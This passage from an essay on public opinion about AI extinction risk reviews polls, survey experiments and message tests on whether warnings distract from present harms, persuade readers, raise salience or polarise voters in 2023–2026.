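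By 2026 the connection was also financial. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next large increase in safety funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings, which would make their employees and early backers rich. AI company staff were among the safety donors who helped defeat Leading the Future, so these ties did not stop people from opposing the industry's political aims, but opposing its growth is a harder test. The funder Austin Chen, in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), asked what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspected that Dustin Moskovitz and other major donors were heavily exposed to such a fall. A treaty that halted AI development could well cause one, and some of the people best able to pay for a campaign for such a treaty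 would then lose a fortune if it succeeded.

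## What surveys and experiments say about the predicted harms and benefits

Freitas-Groff and his critics had no data when they argued about public outreach in 2017. Since then, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether they fear that AI will end humanity, and researchers have run experiments on people who read warnings about this. The results settle some of the earlier predictions fairly well but provide little evidence about others.

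### Extinction and the harms AI already does

Researchers who study bias and surveillance have long objected that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

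Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

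The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
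| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If concern about extinction reduced concern about present harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one of the six is. That one narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June participants were all American, however, so a small effect among Britons remains possible. Even if the estimate is accurate, a fall of 0.42 is less than a twentieth of the scale.

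Participants also thought AI much more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and those who read about extinction still ranked immediate harms as more likely. The simple version of the objection, that fear of extinction makes readers forget about bias and job losses, is probably wrong.

The experiments can't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The critics who spoke to Politico in 2023 were complaining about legislators, who have little time and few staff, so it is harder for them to work on two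 dangers at once than for a voter to worry about both.

### Whether readers can be persuaded

Opponents of publicity had also feared that ordinary people would find extinction from AI absurd, or would hear a weak version of the argument and then resist the strong one. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group founded by Otto Barten, tested people's reactions by asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing an article or a video.

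The Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports that people's median rating rose by more than 2.5 points after they saw an item from The Economist. The items also included an article from TIME. The Observatory suggested that reputable outlets may be better at raising concern, which would weaken the case for advising experts to avoid the press.

A rise that large may exaggerate how much people's views changed. People who answer the same question before and after reading a frightening article can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and they have just spent several minutes thinking only about that subject. A score taken straight afterwards doesn't show whether they will still be worried next month or do anything about it.

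Hoes and Gilardi also asked their questions straight after the reading, but they had a control group and found a much smaller effect. Their headlines moved opinion about AI's capability to cause existential harm by roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the scale, whereas the Economist item moved concern by about 25 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and five headlines are a weaker stimulus than a whole article, but it suggests that the Observatory's method exaggerates the effect.

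The forum post *Paper Summary* describes the Observatory's first study, which Alexia Georgiadis carried out with American and Dutch readers. A commenter there warned against drawing conclusions from unweighted samples recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, because its American users are unusually liberal and educated. By the commenter's figures, 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

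With these reservations, both sets of studies are evidence against the fear that warnings would put people off, since average ratings of the danger rose after people read about it. Neither set tests for the slower damage Cotton-Barratt had in mind, in which someone who hears a poor argument dismisses a good one a year later.

The Observatory has a better measure of what stays in people's minds. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but not anyone who writes only "technology". *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported one result, and a later update put the share at 34 per cent. Each sample had about 300 people, so each figure could be about five points too high or too low. The rise is probably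 real, but its size is uncertain.

### How far concern has grown

The most useful long series comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It polled 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter (YouGov, 2023), and 1,989 adults that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two figures for 2025.

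| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell for most of two years after the many warnings in spring 2023. The first figure may have been too high, which would explain part of the fall. YouGov thought that asking about a pause first might have influenced people's answers, and ran another version that began by asking how likely AI was to end humanity and listed eight other possible causes. But the drop from November 2023 to the end of 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone. It fits one reader's warning to Ó hÉigeartaigh that people who used AI every day without seeing a catastrophe might become more complacent.

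Concern had recovered by June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and more than a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By autumn 2026 it had risen further, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61 per cent among liberals and 44 per cent among conservatives, compared with 42 and 45 per cent in 2023. Unless moderates had become much less worried, overall concern must have passed its 2023 level.

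The most quoted figure from other polls that autumn came from Politico's survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams reported it under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called that outcome "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet in a poll that summer, only 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

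These figures don't conflict, because the questions are different. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could reasonably call that a moderate risk, be very concerned about it, and deny that it is likely. For the same reason, the difference between YouGov's 43 per cent and Politico's 63 per cent doesn't show that fear rose by 20 points in a year.

The share of Americans who think AI is advancing too fast hardly changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent for February. YouGov found 71 per cent in early May (YouGov, 2026) and 63 per cent in July. In October, the Associated Press and NORC found 64 per cent, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Coxon's warning, the most widely read of the year, came between the July and October polls. Quinnipiac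 likewise found little change between March and September in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which stood at 53 per cent. By 2026 most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, so there were fewer people left for a new warning to persuade.

None of these polling series can separate the effect of warnings from the effect of AI itself. YouGov (2023) had tracked for six years how many people in Britain saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The share suddenly rose by ten points in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety issued its statement and ChatGPT became familiar. In the United States, Gallup (2026) found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024, but many of them may have been thinking about jobs or schoolwork rather than extinction.

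### What people are afraid of

People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own, which is the danger MIRI fears. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models deciding for themselves to hurt people.

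A survey from October 2025 suggests that many of these beliefs are loosely held. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) also reports that 61 per cent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. Someone could consistently believe both, since people could destroy themselves with AI no cleverer than they are, but anyone who does has not absorbed the argument about superintelligence.

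This fits the Centre for Effective Altruism's worry about fidelity. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, mentioned the *Terminator* films and said that "people relate to that". His biggest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. How much such misunderstanding matters depends on what people are being asked to support. Someone who fears human misuse has good reason to support outside testing of AI, but may see no need for a treaty against building superintelligence, because they might think keeping AI away from bad people is enough.

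### Agreement without salience

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold if few base their vote on it.

The best evidence on this is a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

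So only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. About one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These ratios are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading issue.

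Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until voters see it affect their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. If they are right, a campaign can prepare people to interpret an accident but can't easily make them care as much as an accident would. The poll preceded the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have mattered to more voters by November.

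Poll questions about importance don't measure an issue's salience unless respondents have to choose between issues, because otherwise they can call everything important. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted economic growth and less environmental harm.

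Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives offered. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI was already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Elmore was right that people would understand "pause", but some who accept a pause seem to prefer a milder option when one is available.

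The milder requests are popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. These results fit well with Wiblin's view in November that majorities agreed but gave the issue too little weight.

### Party by party

Opponents of publicity expected AI safety to become one party's cause. Voters showed no sign of this in 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried about extinction than liberals. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, still found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, but a partisan gap appeared during 2026.

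The table puts Democrats, liberals or Harris voters in one column and Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters in the other, depending on how each pollster grouped respondents. The row on very serious risks comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Date and pollster | Opinion | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
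| 2023, YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| September 2026, YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| May–June 2026, YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| July 2026, YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| October 2026, AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| September 2026, YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
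| September 2026, Politico | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| September 2026, Politico | Pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |

The change between May and July could be partly chance, because each party makes up only a fraction of a sample, and the October figures come from a different pollster. But polarisation has clearly begun, because all the recent gaps between the parties are in the same direction and the gap on extinction has opened since 2023.

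Liberals became much more worried about extinction from AI between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives remained about as worried as before. Polarization has therefore not taken the form people feared most, in which one side adopts a cause and the other turns against it. Republicans do seem to have become less critical of how fast AI companies are moving, although about half still thought AI was developing too fast. Sixty per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, even though Trump dismissed it.

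Voters in both parties also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a representative panel about AI twice during the year (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little, and one of the center's analysts concluded that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". A Republican legislator who wants safety rules therefore disagrees with the White House but probably not with most Republican voters.

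Public warnings are only one possible cause of the new partisan gap. Liberals may have grown more hostile to AI because Trump, whom they dislike, was promoting it, and Republicans may have followed him. If the polls are right, the gap over the speed of AI development had begun to widen by July, before his officials started attacking effective altruism by name in September. An experiment could test whether party cues change people's views by telling some people that Democrats favour a safety law, others that Republicans do, and a third group nothing.

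### Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

In the most direct test of different messages on ordinary people, messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State to test the messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). The results count against Soares's argument that blunt talk of extinction works better than talk of lesser dangers.

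The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily place themselves in a story about the end of humanity. It is easier to picture a child talking to a chatbot, or a firm that no longer needs a bookkeeper. The Zurich experiments fit this explanation, since participants thought immediate harms were much more likely.

People who could be mobilised may still not act. PauseAI, for example, had approached artists and got no response. The result also doesn't show what people would ask for once mobilised. Leicht had warned that a movement built on other grievances would end up pursuing those grievances, and parents alarmed about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit.

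People who fear extinction would learn more from an experiment that showed one group a message about jobs and another a message about extinction, then asked both whether they would support a treaty against superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi collected some similar data, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on what people believed AI could do.

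Judging by the polls, a message between the two might work. In October, "keeping AI under human control" got as much support as protecting workers. It also describes what the safety community wants, without requiring anyone to imagine the death of everybody they know. But the poll didn't test it as a campaign message, so the idea still needs testing.

The tests don't refute Soares, who was mostly writing about conversations with officials. Officials may react differently from the public because they have the power to act on what they hear. The tests suggest that campaigners' fear of extinction may be a poor way to open a conversation with a stranger, but they give campaigners no reason to hide it.

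It also matters who gives the warning. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in those leaders. The signatures of chief executives made the 2023 statement newsworthy, but a campaign that relied on them in 2026 would be addressing an audience that mostly distrusts those executives.

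### Predictions that no study can settle

No survey can show whether warnings about AI sped up the race to build it, because the people who mattered were a small number of investors and founders, and nobody can know how the past decade would have gone without Bostrom's book. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, doubts that talk of extinction caused the recent surge of investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. That is plausible for the years since 2022, but it can't explain OpenAI's founding in 2015, before ChatGPT existed. The evidence on whether warnings contributed to the founding is a handful of emails and recollections.

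Researchers also cannot measure whether earlier publicity would have produced worse laws, as Karnofsky feared in 2016. They could compare countries where people worried about AI early with countries where they did not, but those countries would also differ in their industries, courts and habits of regulating. People would also disagree about whether a given law was bad, just as Karnofsky considered slower AI research a harm while Grace considered it the goal.

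Polls are also poor at showing what quiet advice achieved. If an adviser talked a minister out of a foolish rule in 2019, the rule doesn't exist and there is probably no record of the conversation. There would be similarly little evidence if a company trained its model more carefully because a friend on the safety team asked.

People could test the competing views on how to talk to legislators, but mostly haven't. An organisation planning a few hundred briefings could randomly choose which offices hear first about extinction and which hear first about cyberattacks or biological weapons, then count how many legislators agree to a second meeting, speak publicly or sponsor a bill. The US Congress and the British Parliament are large enough for such a test to distinguish a real effect from chance, but too few people matter for AI policy in France.
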